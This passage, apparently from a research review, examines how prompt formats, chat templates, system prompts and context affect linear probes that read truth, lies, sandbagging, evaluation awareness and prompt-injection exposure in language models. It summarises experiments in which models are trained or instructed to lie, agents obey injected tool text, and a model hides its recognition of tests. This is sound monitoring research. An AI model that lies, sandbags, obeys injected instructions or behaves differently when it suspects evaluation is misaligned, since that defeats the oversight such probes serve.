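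The transfer results of Poulis and colleagues fit this account about as well as they fit a stored assessment. If true equations and true facts both lead the model to answer "Yes", a probe trained on equations can learn the direction for an upcoming "Yes" and apply it to cities. The probe would also fail on long lists of cities if the model answers those wrongly. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so their data cannot rule out this account.

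Two details count against the simplest version of the objection, that the probe detects only the word the model is about to produce. First, directions agreed across questions that call for different words, such as "Yes" and "True", though a general direction for affirmative answers would also explain this. Second, one question was "Are you able to evaluate the following statement according to its truthfulness?", and the literal answer is "Yes" whether the statement is true or false. If the model took the question literally, a probe that detected only the coming word should have failed, but the model may have treated it as an ordinary request for a verdict.

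Jayabahu tested the link to output words more directly, using the game where a model reports a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He removed from the hidden states the direction that separates the two possible answer tokens, then refitted the probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.997. The probe did not depend on that one direction, though other directions could still encode the answer.

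### Cases where judgement and answer differ

If a model always answers correctly, its answers match the truth, so the data cannot show which of the two a probe has learned. This is the case in Jayabahu's ally trials. His rival trials reverse the relation between the answers and the truth. In his main experiments, he also assigned new letters to the two answers on every trial, so that no letter consistently meant 0 or 1.

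He trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer. The required answer on rival trials is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe scored 0.994 at detecting the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for truth on the same hidden states. The hidden states therefore still encoded the truth when the model lied, and whether a probe ranked it correctly depended on the probe's training data.

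The reversal does not always occur. Two other models gave the rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally trials still scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Where ally-trained probes reversed at the final layer, those at earlier layers had ranked rival trials correctly. Poulis and colleagues measured their transfer gains at layer 25 of 32, late enough that the model may already have prepared an answer.

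Jayabahu's probe for both roles had about twice as many training examples, so the different labels may not explain all of its advantage. A larger limitation is that the probe could be reading a copy of the input, because the system prompt contains the bit. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in deeper layers, which simple copying would not explain. But no model he tested lied reliably in that version.

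Another way to separate judgement from answer is to read the hidden state before asking the model for a verdict. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, did this with four instruction-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions about maths and film actors, and Lu recorded the hidden state at the end of the answer. Lu then used a separate prompt to ask the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Because attention is causal, the second prompt could not affect the recorded state.

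Lu focused on correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. A direction built from the model's verdicts in one subject predicted its verdicts in the other, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The hidden states therefore carried information about the verdict before the prompt requested one. This is good evidence for a signal that exists apart from a prepared "Yes" or "No", and it weakens the case for asking the model for a verdict.

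Lu also built directions from correctness labels, without using the model's verdicts. In all eight tests across subjects, these directions ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. A probe trained on correctness can therefore follow the model's verdict when the two conflict. Ordinary test data would not show this, because correctness and the model's verdict usually agree.

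The pattern also held without the words "Yes" and "No". On multiple-choice questions, Lu had the models answer with X or Y and swapped the meanings of the letters. The verdict direction outperformed the correctness direction in all 16 comparisons, although four of the confidence intervals included zero. Lu selected cases with confident verdicts, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are. The signal may also reflect the model's commitment to an answer it has just given, rather than a check of whether that answer is right.

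Experiments on harmful requests add causal evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt. Adding either direction to the hidden states can make a chat model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone do not distinguish the two. They therefore took harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", to which the expected reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction made the models reply with words such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still tended to produce "No". If the harmfulness direction only made the models refuse, it should also have produced "No".

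Reading a few tokens before the answer can reduce the influence of the coming reply on truth probes too. Zou and colleagues added a misleading hint in which the user says what they think the answer is, then compared accuracy at the prompt's last token with accuracy at the tokens of the word "truthfulness" slightly earlier. For LLaMA-2-Chat-7B on TruthfulQA, the hint lowered accuracy from 53.9% to 37.9% at the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% at the middle token of "truthfulness". But in the 70B model, on a set of school science questions, the probe lost more of its accuracy at the final token of "truthfulness" (28.6%) than at the prompt's last token (22.5%).

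For a truth probe under a question template, a direct test would be to reverse the question. The experimenter trains the probe with "Is the following correct?" and tests it with "Is the following incorrect?". An assessment of the statement should keep its sign, while the right answer changes from "Yes" to "No" for every true statement. Suppose the probe's score is

score = aT + bY + noise

where T is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and Y is +1 if the model is about to answer "Yes" and −1 if it is about to answer "No". If the model answers correctly, the distance between the two classes is 2(a + b) under the original question and 2(a − b) under the reversed one. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe with a = 1 and b = 0.5, which relies mostly on the assessment, and a probe with a = 0.5 and b = 1, which relies mostly on the answer, both have an AUROC of 1.00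 under the original question. Under the reversed question, the assessment probe scores 0.92 and the answer probe 0.08.

Poulis and colleagues didn't use any questions for which "No" is the right answer to a true statement. Testing this would also require recording the model's answers, because if the model mishandled the word "incorrect", Y would stay equal to T and an answer probe would look like an assessment probe. Training a single probe on both wordings would push b towards zero, just as training on allies and rivals together separated the true bit from the required answer.

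## Chat markup and system prompts

Chat markup is usually added to a prompt by software, whereas a researcher types a question such as "Is the following correct?" An instruction-tuned model comes with a chat template, which software such as Hugging Face's library uses to turn a list of messages into one sequence of tokens. The table shows the Paris statement formatted with two such templates. Commas separate tokens, and Llama's two line breaks form a single token.

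| Part of the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | start of text | start of text |
| System turn | start of header, "system", end of header, two line breaks, (two lines of dates), end of turn | none |
| User header | start of header, "user", end of header, two line breaks | start of turn, "user", line break |
| Item | The city of Paris is in France. | The city of Paris is in France. |
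| End of the user's turn | end of turn | end of turn, line break |
| Assistant header | start of header, "assistant", end of header, two line breaks | start of turn, "model", line break |

Five template tokens follow the statement in both models, but the third from the end is "assistant" in Llama and the start-of-turn marker in Gemma.

### Choices that the template forces

Llama's prompt has a system turn even when the researcher supplies no system message. The Llama-3.1 template adds one with the model's knowledge cutoff month and a date for "today", which is 26 July 2024 unless the researcher changes it. The Llama-3.2 template takes today's date from the computer's clock when it can, so the same script can produce different hidden states on different days. Qwen2.5's template adds a sentence introducing the model as Qwen and as a helpful assistant, but only when the conversation has no system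 message, so an empty system message and a missing one produce different prompts.

Gemma-2 has no system role, and its template raises an error if a conversation contains a system message. A common workaround is to put the instruction at the start of the user's turn. An experiment that compares system prompts in Llama and Gemma-2 this way changes both the model and the role that holds the instruction.

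Hugging Face's library omits the assistant header by default. Without it, the Llama prompt ends at the end-of-turn marker, so a probe on "the last token" reads a token four positions earlier. To probe a half-written assistant reply, the researcher also has to stop the template from closing that turn and opening a new one.

A researcher can instead skip the markup and give a chat model plain text. This makes comparison with a base model easier, because base models have had little or no training on the markup. But developers fine-tune chat models on conversations in markup, and users' messages reach the model in the same form, so a probe intended as a monitor should normally be trained on text with markup too. Leaving out the markup can also change how the text is split into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer merges a period with any line breaks directly after it, so if a blank line follows the Paris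 statement, the period has no token of its own. In the chat template, the end-of-turn marker prevents the merge.

### Why a constant token has a varying hidden state

The text of the assistant header is the same in every prompt, but its hidden states are not. For one header token after layer L,

h(x) = e + Σ [A_ℓ(x) + F_ℓ(x)], summed over layers ℓ = 1 to L

Here e is the token's vector, A_ℓ is what attention adds from the tokens up to that point, and F_ℓ is what the layer's feed-forward network computes from the token's own state. Since e is the same for every item, and F_ℓ can differ only if the state already differs, any difference between items must first come from attention.

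This can make the header a better place to compare items than each item's last word, where the hidden state also varies with the word itself. Training encourages the model to carry information to the header, because the next token is the first of the reply, and predicting it well may depend on whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. The prepared-answer objection therefore applies to the header as much as to the colon in "Answer:".

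Hidden states at the assistant header can encode information about earlier text as well as the coming reply. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, studied agents, which are models that call tools such as an email client. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. They labelled each assistant turn positive if the latest tool result contained such an attack, whether or not the agent obeyed it, and trained linear probes on a token at the assistant header.

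They trained on eight combinations of tasks, attack and system prompt, and tested on 16 others that had no task, attack or system prompt in common with the training set. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. They chose which layer to report by its score on the test combinations, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. When they compared reading positions in two Qwen models, the signal was strongest and most consistent near the assistant header. It could persist after the model's reasoning but weakened once the model had written a tool call.

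Dong and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the injected text until the agent obeyed it. On prompts from 500 successful attacks per model, the best of the existing probes scored 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. A probe that detected only an upcoming refusal would have failed on these prompts, because the agent obeyed the injected text.

The signal does not depend on chat markup either. Dong and colleagues gave the same conversations to the base versions of the two Qwen models as plain-text dialogue and trained new probes, which reached 0.964 and 0.945. Because the probes were new, the result does not show whether a probe trained on markup would work on plain text.

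### Evaluation awareness at the header

Results are much weaker for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, which leaves researchers with no label for training or checking a probe. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a label by building a model organism, a model trained to have the property being studied. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognizes an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tested whether ten linear probes from the original model could predict the sign from the organism's hidden states at 11 positions.

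They call the last token of the assistant header the strongest site. The best probe there came from reasoning in which the original model had mentioned evaluation, and its median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.661. Four contrastive directions had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56. Each was the difference in mean hidden state between prompts such as "You are currently being tested:" and "You are currently being deployed:". Two methods that do not use linear probes also did best at the header. The Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a hidden state makes more likely, reached a median of 0.717. An activation oracle, a copy of the model trained to answer questions about hidden states, reached 0.632.

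The best probe's median of 0.661 is not close to its score on any single benchmark. The probe scored 0.850 on a set of reasoning tasks (BBH) and 0.794 on real users' conversations (WildChat), but 0.527 and 0.512 on two sets of prompts with cues meant to trigger evaluation awareness. Donnelly and colleagues also scored 12 neutral directions as a baseline. The 95th percentile of these baseline scores at the header was 0.692, above the best probe's median. Two other probes had slightly higher medians in the user's turn, with 0.687 at its first token and 0.662 over its last ten. The case for the header therefore rests largely on WildChat, where the best probe scored 0.677 or less at every other position.

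When a token's text varies between prompts, a probe's score there can simply reflect the wording, as the BBH results show. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. At the first token of the user's turn, the hidden state can depend only on that word and the text before it. Almost any direction will therefore separate the prompts, with an AUROC near 1 or near 0, and two versions of the Jacobian lens scored 0.975 and 0.022. The header token's text is the same in every prompt, although attention can still carry information about the first word to it.

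The contrastive directions may have failed partly because Donnelly and colleagues computed them on different prompts and tokens from those they applied them to. They computed the directions at the final colon or period of short prompts with an explicit statement of whether the model is under test, then applied them to header tokens after prompts from which the model has to infer this. One of the directions did affect behaviour, since adding it to the hidden states raised the rate of section signs on WildChat from 14.8% to 37.5%, but at the header it ranked WildChat prompts no better than chance (0.477).

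The section sign was associated with cases in which the original model had remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, but not with cases in which it had suspected the user of testing it. An accurate probe for suspicion about the user's intent could therefore score badly against this label.

### Averaging over template tokens

When a probe reads an average over many tokens and some of them are template text, the item's length affects the result. Suppose k template tokens come before an item of n tokens, and let c and x̄ be the average hidden states of the template and item tokens. The overall average is

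h̄ = (n · x̄ + k · c) / (n + k) = x̄ + [k / (n + k)] · (c − x̄)

Because the template comes first, c is the same for every item. If all items had the same length, the template would shrink the item's contribution and add a constant, which centring would remove. When lengths differ, the weight on c also differs, so centring cannot remove it.

Suppose 20 template tokens each score 10 along the probe direction, while each token of a statement scores 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Averaged over all tokens, an eight-token statement scores 7.4 if true and 6.9 if false, while a 20-token statement scores 5.5 if true and 4.5 if false. The long true statement therefore ranks below the short false one. The start-of-text token can make the problem worse, because in many models its hidden state has a much larger norm than that of any ordinary token. Averaging over only the statement's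 tokens avoids the problem.

Template tokens that come after the item add information about it, but including them in the average mixes readings of the item's words with readings of the model's upcoming reply.

Fixed text inside a reply can have a similar effect. A 2026 experiment used probes trained on 287 role-playing dialogues to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. The experimenter replaced each of the 912 test replies, which answered multiple-choice questions, with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the option the reply had chosen. One probe averaged over the whole reply and another over its last four tokens.

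The experimenter chose the four-token window using other models, then settled on the main measure before analysing the test model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This measure was the change in AUROC that the fixed sentence caused under whole-reply averaging, minus the change it caused under four-token averaging.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
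| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The same edit raised AUROC under one averaging rule and lowered it under the other, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). A paper that omits the averaging rule has therefore not fully described its measurement. The experiment does not isolate format as the cause, because the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had made a reply count as deceptive, and each averaging rule had its own trained probe. With the fixed sentence, both probes still ranked honest replies above deceptive ones.

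The experimenter later found that, for some training dialogues, the code had opened a new assistant turn where it should have continued an existing one. Correcting this markup error changed the main result only from 0.400 to 0.395.

### A system prompt that tells the model to lie

A system prompt often changes what the model does, so if a probe's score changes under a new system prompt, the probe may be making an error or correctly detecting a difference in the model. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a large change in behaviour by asking models to judge statements as "True" or "False" under three instructions. One told the model that it was honest and should assess the statement correctly, one told it that it was dishonest and should do so incorrectly, and one was neutral. The paper does not specify whether the instruction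 went in the system turn or the user turn, though Gemma-2's standard template would have allowed only the user turn.

On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 97.1% correctly under the truthful instruction, 97.3% under the neutral one and 10.3% under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues trained probes on the last token before the reply to predict the answer the instruction called for. At layer 16 of Llama, a type of probe designed to separate truth from negation averaged 82.6% accuracy under the truthful instruction, 85.6% under the neutral one and 79.2% under the deceptive one.

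Long and colleagues write that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. They take this to suggest that the model preserves the facts and switches its answer late. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, so the boundary could be different each time. Also, under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer to every true statement is "False", so any probe that predicts the instructed answer also predicts truth once its sign is reversed. Accuracy within that condition therefore can't show whether a probe detects truth or the instructed answer.

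A transfer test could show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's answer. If a probe trained under the truthful instruction were applied unchanged under the deceptive one, an AUROC near 1 would indicate that it tracks truth, and one near 0 that it tracks the answer. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes gave both results on rival trials, depending on the layer.

Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state with a few active features out of many thousands. For each instruction, they averaged the features over a dataset. The averages for the truthful and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in Llama, while the average for the deceptive instruction diverged from them most sharply between layers 10 and 16. They conclude that deceptive instructions reshape the model's truth axis.

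This comparison measures something close to the template term a(t), so it does not support that conclusion. Averaging over equal numbers of true and false statements cancels most of what distinguishes them, and a constant shift leaves the truth direction unchanged. The shift also may not reflect deception, since the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", which the other two lack. A useful control would be a prompt that contains the same words but asks for correct answers, such as one that forbids dishonest or deceptive replies.

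### When the shift is the signal

In other cases, researchers want to measure the constant shift itself. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied models that had learned bad behaviour under one system prompt. Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well. Inoculation prompting reduces this by adding a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." With an empty system prompt, the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time, but restoring the original prompt brought the rate back up to 48.1%.

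They wanted to predict which other system prompts would bring the behaviour back. For each of 18 prompts, they recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply and computed its cosine similarity to the average state from the inoculated training examples. They averaged this similarity over a set of questions, then measured the rate of harmful answers on a different set. The rank correlation between similarity and the rate of harmful answers was 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 14-billion one. Similarity between the texts of the prompts, measured with a separate embedding model, correlated less strongly with the rate of harmful answers, at 0.67 and 0.51.

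The difference was larger in a second experiment, where the habit was writing in capital letters and the inoculation prompt was "You always capitalize your responses." Across 20 prompts, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for hidden-state similarity, and −0.24 and −0.19 for text similarity. A likely reason is that "Do not write in uppercase." is close to the inoculation prompt in topic but has the opposite meaning.

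Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation, which inflates the numbers somewhat, and they tested only Qwen2.5 models. For capital letters, the chosen layers were at the very end of the network, where the last token's state largely determines the first word of the reply, so the similarity may partly measure whether the model is about to write in capitals. This explanation is weaker for harmful advice, because the chosen layers were 16 and 32, well before the end. The result is also only a correlation, since they did not test whether changing the hidden states changes the behaviour.

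Averaging the similarity over questions removes much of what is specific to each question and leaves mainly the effect of the system prompt. Centring the hidden states separately for each system prompt would therefore remove most of the information that predicted the behaviour. Centring suits a truth probe, because a system prompt does not change whether a factual statement is true. But it can remove the signal a probe needs to detect a disposition, such as a tendency to give harmful advice.

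### Probe error or changed disposition

As with reworded instructions, whether a changed score is an error depends on what the probe is meant to detect. An instruction to lie should not change a truth probe's score, but it should change the score of a probe for the model's next answer if that answer changes. A lie detector should respond only when the model actually lies, so testing one requires a record of the model's answers.

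The models that Long and colleagues tested differed widely in how well they followed the deceptive instruction. Mistral-7B still judged 92.2% of affirmative statements correctly. A lie detector that gave high scores to nearly all of Mistral's answers under that instruction would be detecting the instruction, not lies. Gemma-2-2B was right 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce, so its wrong answers are poor examples of lies.

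Comparing lies and honest answers given under the same system prompt can separate the instruction from the behaviour. The constant shift that the prompt adds to probe scores is then the same for both, so it doesn't affect AUROC. This requires enough answers of both kinds, and some correct answers under a deceptive instruction may be failed attempts to lie. Removing the system prompt before scoring also prevents a probe from detecting the instruction directly, but it takes away the context that made the model lie.

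Testing a probe for a disposition requires comparing its scores across system prompts and measuring behaviour separately under each. Telling the model organism that it was under evaluation raised the rate of section signs on WildChat from 14.8% to 62.1%, and telling it that it was not under evaluation lowered the rate to 0.2%. A good probe for evaluation awareness should have a higher average score under the first statement and a lower one under the second. Its average score should also stay roughly constant across rewordings that don't change the rate, because otherwise the probe may be tracking the wording.

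AUROC within one system prompt measures something different, and it can fall for reasons other than probe error. When Donnelly and colleagues told the organism that it was under evaluation, the best header probe's AUROC on WildChat dropped from 0.794 to 0.583. A constant shift in the probe's scores cannot cause such a drop. The system prompt may have changed how the model represents evaluation. Alternatively, once the model had been told, the section sign may have depended less on the test-like features of each prompt that the probe had been picking up. The drop would then come from a change in what the label measures rather than in what the probe measures.

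## Premises, few-shot examples and earlier turns

Researchers also put a premise, a set of labelled examples or a long conversation on the same subject before an item. This text bears on the item or changes what counts as a correct reply, whereas "Answer:" or an assistant header carries no information about a fact such as where Paris is.

### The invariance argument

One might expect a truth probe to ignore such text, for the following reason:

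1. A truth probe reads what the model takes to be true.
2. The text around a statement does not change what the model takes to be true.
3. Therefore the text around a statement should not change the probe's reading.

The conclusion follows, but both premises can be false. Context can supply evidence that changes what a sensible reader takes to be true. If a prompt contains last week's news that a bridge has closed, a probe on "The bridge is open" should reflect the closure. Context can also set up a fiction. The model's information about the real world stays the same, but the model has to track what is true in the story to predict the next sentence, and the probe may read that instead. Finally, context can establish a labelling rule. After several examples that mark true statements as FALSE, a model may retain its information about the facts but prepare to output the opposite label, which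 will flip the output of a probe that reads the upcoming answer.

Unrelated text could matter too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model learned to separate the two linearly. For a model that has learned how true and false statements occur together, a falsehood about one subject is some evidence that the next statement is false, even if it is about something else.

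### One false statement in four contexts

The table places "The city of Oslo is in Chile" in four contexts and gives the correct reading in each for three probes with different targets. The expected answer is the word the model would produce if it were then prompted for "TRUE" or "FALSE".

| Text before the statement | World truth | Truth in context | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | false | false | FALSE |
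| The capital of Chile is Oslo. | false | true | TRUE if the model accepts the premise, otherwise FALSE |
| Ana dreamed that Oslo and Santiago had changed places. She opened her atlas and read: | false | true | TRUE if the question is about the dream, FALSE if it is about the real world |
| Lima is in Peru: FALSE. Rome is in Japan: TRUE. Cairo is in Egypt: FALSE. | false | false | TRUE if the model follows the examples |

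The invariance argument gives the right result only when the target is world truth. Even then, the probe can read only the model's own estimate, which a false premise might change if it concerns a town the model knows little about. The mislabelled examples separate the other two targets, truth in context and the expected answer. They misdescribe three other cities and contain no claim about Oslo, so they change the expected answer but the statement about Oslo is still false in context.

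A researcher also has to run "The city of Oslo is in Norway" in a matching version of each context. With only the false statement's score, the researcher can't tell whether the context shifts both statements' scores by the same amount or affects them differently.

The labels are debatable in fiction, because a sentence in a dream may count as neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) study this in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* by measuring how far a probe's boundary moves when the working definition of truth changes.

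### Premises that support, contradict or don't matter

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how premises change a probe's output for a later statement, the hypothesis. Their science prompts open with a multiple-choice question, such as when New York has its shortest period of daylight. A relevant premise follows, for example that December falls in New York's winter, and the prompt labels it correct or incorrect. The hypothesis comes last and labels an answer, such as "June", in the same way. The probe reads the model's activations at the period after that final label.

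A second dataset, SNLI, uses descriptions of a picture that the model can't see. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" entails "The children are wet". For both datasets, Schouten and colleagues also replaced the premise with an irrelevant one or with random letters.

They distinguish three kinds of belief that a probe might measure. A prior belief about the hypothesis ignores the premise. A conditional belief assumes that what the prompt asserts is true. A marginal belief uses the probability the model assigns to the premise, so it stays the same whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise. All three are coherent, but a probe that responds to premises cannot measure conditional and marginal belief at once.

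Some changes are errors under any of the three. An irrelevant premise or a string of random letters should leave the probability where it was. For a conditional belief, denying a premise that entails the hypothesis should never make the hypothesis more likely. If Q entails H, then

P(H) = P(Q) + P(not Q) · P(H | not Q)

so P(H | not Q) cannot exceed P(H). To compare probes, Schouten and colleagues divided each error by the effect of the affirmed premise. For random letters, the score is

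|p(h; random letters) − p(h)| / |p(h; affirmed premise) − p(h)|

where p(h) is the probe's probability for the hypothesis with no premise. A score of 1 means that the random letters moved the probe as far as the real premise did.

The table gives results for logistic regression on Llama-2-7B, at each probe's most accurate layer. "Wrong-way denial" measures how far a denied premise moves the probability in the same direction as the affirmed one. "Affirm–deny gap" is the distance between the readings for the affirmed and denied premises, which would be 0 for a marginal belief. Both use the same scale as the other errors.

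| | Science, trained without premises | Science, trained with premises | SNLI, trained without premises | SNLI, trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with affirmed premise | 93% | 96% | 85% | 95% |
| Entailed hypothesis, premise affirmed | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Entailed hypothesis, premise denied | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Contradicted hypothesis, premise affirmed | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
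| Contradicted hypothesis, premise denied | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Error from random letters | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Error from irrelevant premise | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 0.61 |
| Wrong-way denial | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Affirm–deny gap | 1.36 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 0.42 |

On the science questions, the probes' outputs behaved much like conditional beliefs, because denying a premise usually shifted the hypothesis's score in the opposite direction from affirming it. This was true even of probes trained without premises. In Llama-2-7B, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe did better than chance on hypotheses presented alone but was unaffected by premises. Training on statements without premises is therefore not enough to produce a probe for world truth.

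On the picture descriptions, the probe trained without premises gave "The children are wet" a higher probability when the prompt denied that four children were playing in water than when it affirmed this. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had picked up statistical patterns in the hypotheses, since SNLI's labels are partly predictable from the hypothesis alone. Part of this reversal may also be reasonable. People who hear that "four children are playing in some water" is an incorrect description may guess that there are three children, all of them wet. The inequality above accounts only for Q being false, but the fact that somebody proposed the description is also evidence about the picture.

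The effect of random letters cannot be justified in this way. Training with premises roughly halved it in the 7-billion-parameter model, but using a larger model did not reliably reduce it. On science questions, the corresponding probe trained without premises on Llama-2-13B had an error of 1.80. These scores need careful interpretation because they are ratios, and a small denominator makes them large. If a model already encodes when New York's days are shortest, a real premise may barely change the probe's output, and a tiny change from random letters will then look as large as the real effect.

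Schouten and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction in its reasoning. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they moved the hidden states at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false". The probability of entailed hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. If later tokens had only copied the shift, both probabilities would have fallen, so the model seems to use a premise's position along the direction when it evaluates what follows. The effect was smaller when the direction came from logistic regression than when it came from the difference of class means.

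Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure how far context turns the truth direction. They prompted a model to support and to refute each statement, with and without a relevant passage. In each case, they subtracted the hidden state for the false completion from the one for the true completion. Across four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the resulting vectors with and without a passage were nearly at right angles in early layers and most similar in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vectors further than passages that agreed with it.

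This is weaker evidence about truth than it appears. A statement's truth only decides which of the two hidden states gets the minus sign, and changing the sign of both vectors doesn't change the angle between them, so the angle would be the same if every label were wrong. It measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. The contradicting passages were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51.

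### Correct and false examples

Few-shot examples usually concern other items, so they are closer to the irrelevant premises than to the relevant ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that false examples did little harm. They trained four kinds of probe on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using plain statements about six subjects, including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They then tested the probes on question-answer pairs from MMLU and TriviaQA. For MMLU, they took 50 questions from each of 57 subjects and paired each question once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. For TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short answers, the model generated 20 answers to each question.

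For MMLU, Bao and colleagues compared a prompt with no examples, one with five correctly answered examples, and one with two correct examples followed by three incorrect ones. Examples generally raised AUROC, and they describe the effects of the two sets as near identical. They conclude that the probes detect the truth of the final question and answer, while the earlier examples serve as context. Probes trained on plain statements also tended to rank MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that the model can't answer many MMLU questions, so its hidden states contain nothing that corresponds to the correct label for them.

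Examples improved ranking, as measured by AUROC, but not always calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy). On these two question sets, calibration improved only for a support vector machine on TriviaQA. A monitor with a fixed threshold may therefore not benefit from the gain in AUROC.

Bao and colleagues used the same kind of probe to filter the TriviaQA answers that the model had generated after 20 examples. Before filtering, 55.29% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of all the answers, and 64.06% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore kept about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones. About four in five of the rejected answers were wrong. A plain-statement probe can thus still work after a large change of format but be a weak filter.

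They also tested tasks in which the prompt contains the source of the answer, such as a science passage or a news article. Probes again transferred successfully to these tasks, and examples generally helped. But when a passage is true of the world, truth in context and world truth are the same, so success on such passages does not show which one a probe detects, whereas a test with the Oslo premise would.

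The MMLU result also doesn't settle what happens when a model can infer a rule from the examples. Multiple-choice questions have several wrong options, and two of the five examples were correct, so a model could not work out from them which wrong option to choose next. With TRUE and FALSE labels, consistent mistakes define a rule because there is only one wrong label. The layer being probed may also matter. Bao and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier work in which early layers were insensitive to false demonstrations.

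Other experiments confirm that examples can build up a representation of the task in the hidden states. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) took the hidden state of the colon before the answer from prompts with eight examples, inserted it into prompts with none, and measured how much of the eight-example accuracy this restored. A probe on that colon may therefore read a state that contains the rule as well as the item.

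Context can also change how a model represents ordinary words. In *ICLR* (in-context learning of representations, 2025), models received long sequences of words produced by random walks on a graph. As the context grew, the words' hidden states suddenly reorganized to match the graph. When the words already had a strong order, such as the days of the week, the representations still encoded the graph, but it did not override that order. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found a similar change in Gemma-2-27B as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Layer 2 stayed the same, while layers 22 and 44 reorganized. These experiments did not involve truth, but they give a reason to check probes on middle and late layers after long contexts, even if the early layers are stable.

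### A conversation that reverses the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the corresponding test for truth in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma-3-27B and yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. For each question, they supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the assistant's reply and recorded the hidden state at that word. They then trained a logistic regression on these states to separate true answers from false ones.

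They began with a conversation similar to the mislabelled examples in the Oslo table. The user says it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers, and the assistant plays along, then answers two questions falsely. The first exchange weakened the separation between true and false answers on held-out questions. After the two examples, false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction for ethical and unethical answers flipped in the same way.

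This seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that false examples had almost no effect. But the opposite-day prompt contains an explicit rule, and a yes/no answer has only one opposite. Bao and colleagues also used a smaller model without instruction tuning. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

The flipped probe was probably tracking the answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it on questions from both the empty prompt and the opposite-day prompt, so that the expected answer was not always the true one in the training data. Jayabahu used the same idea when training jointly on allies and rivals.

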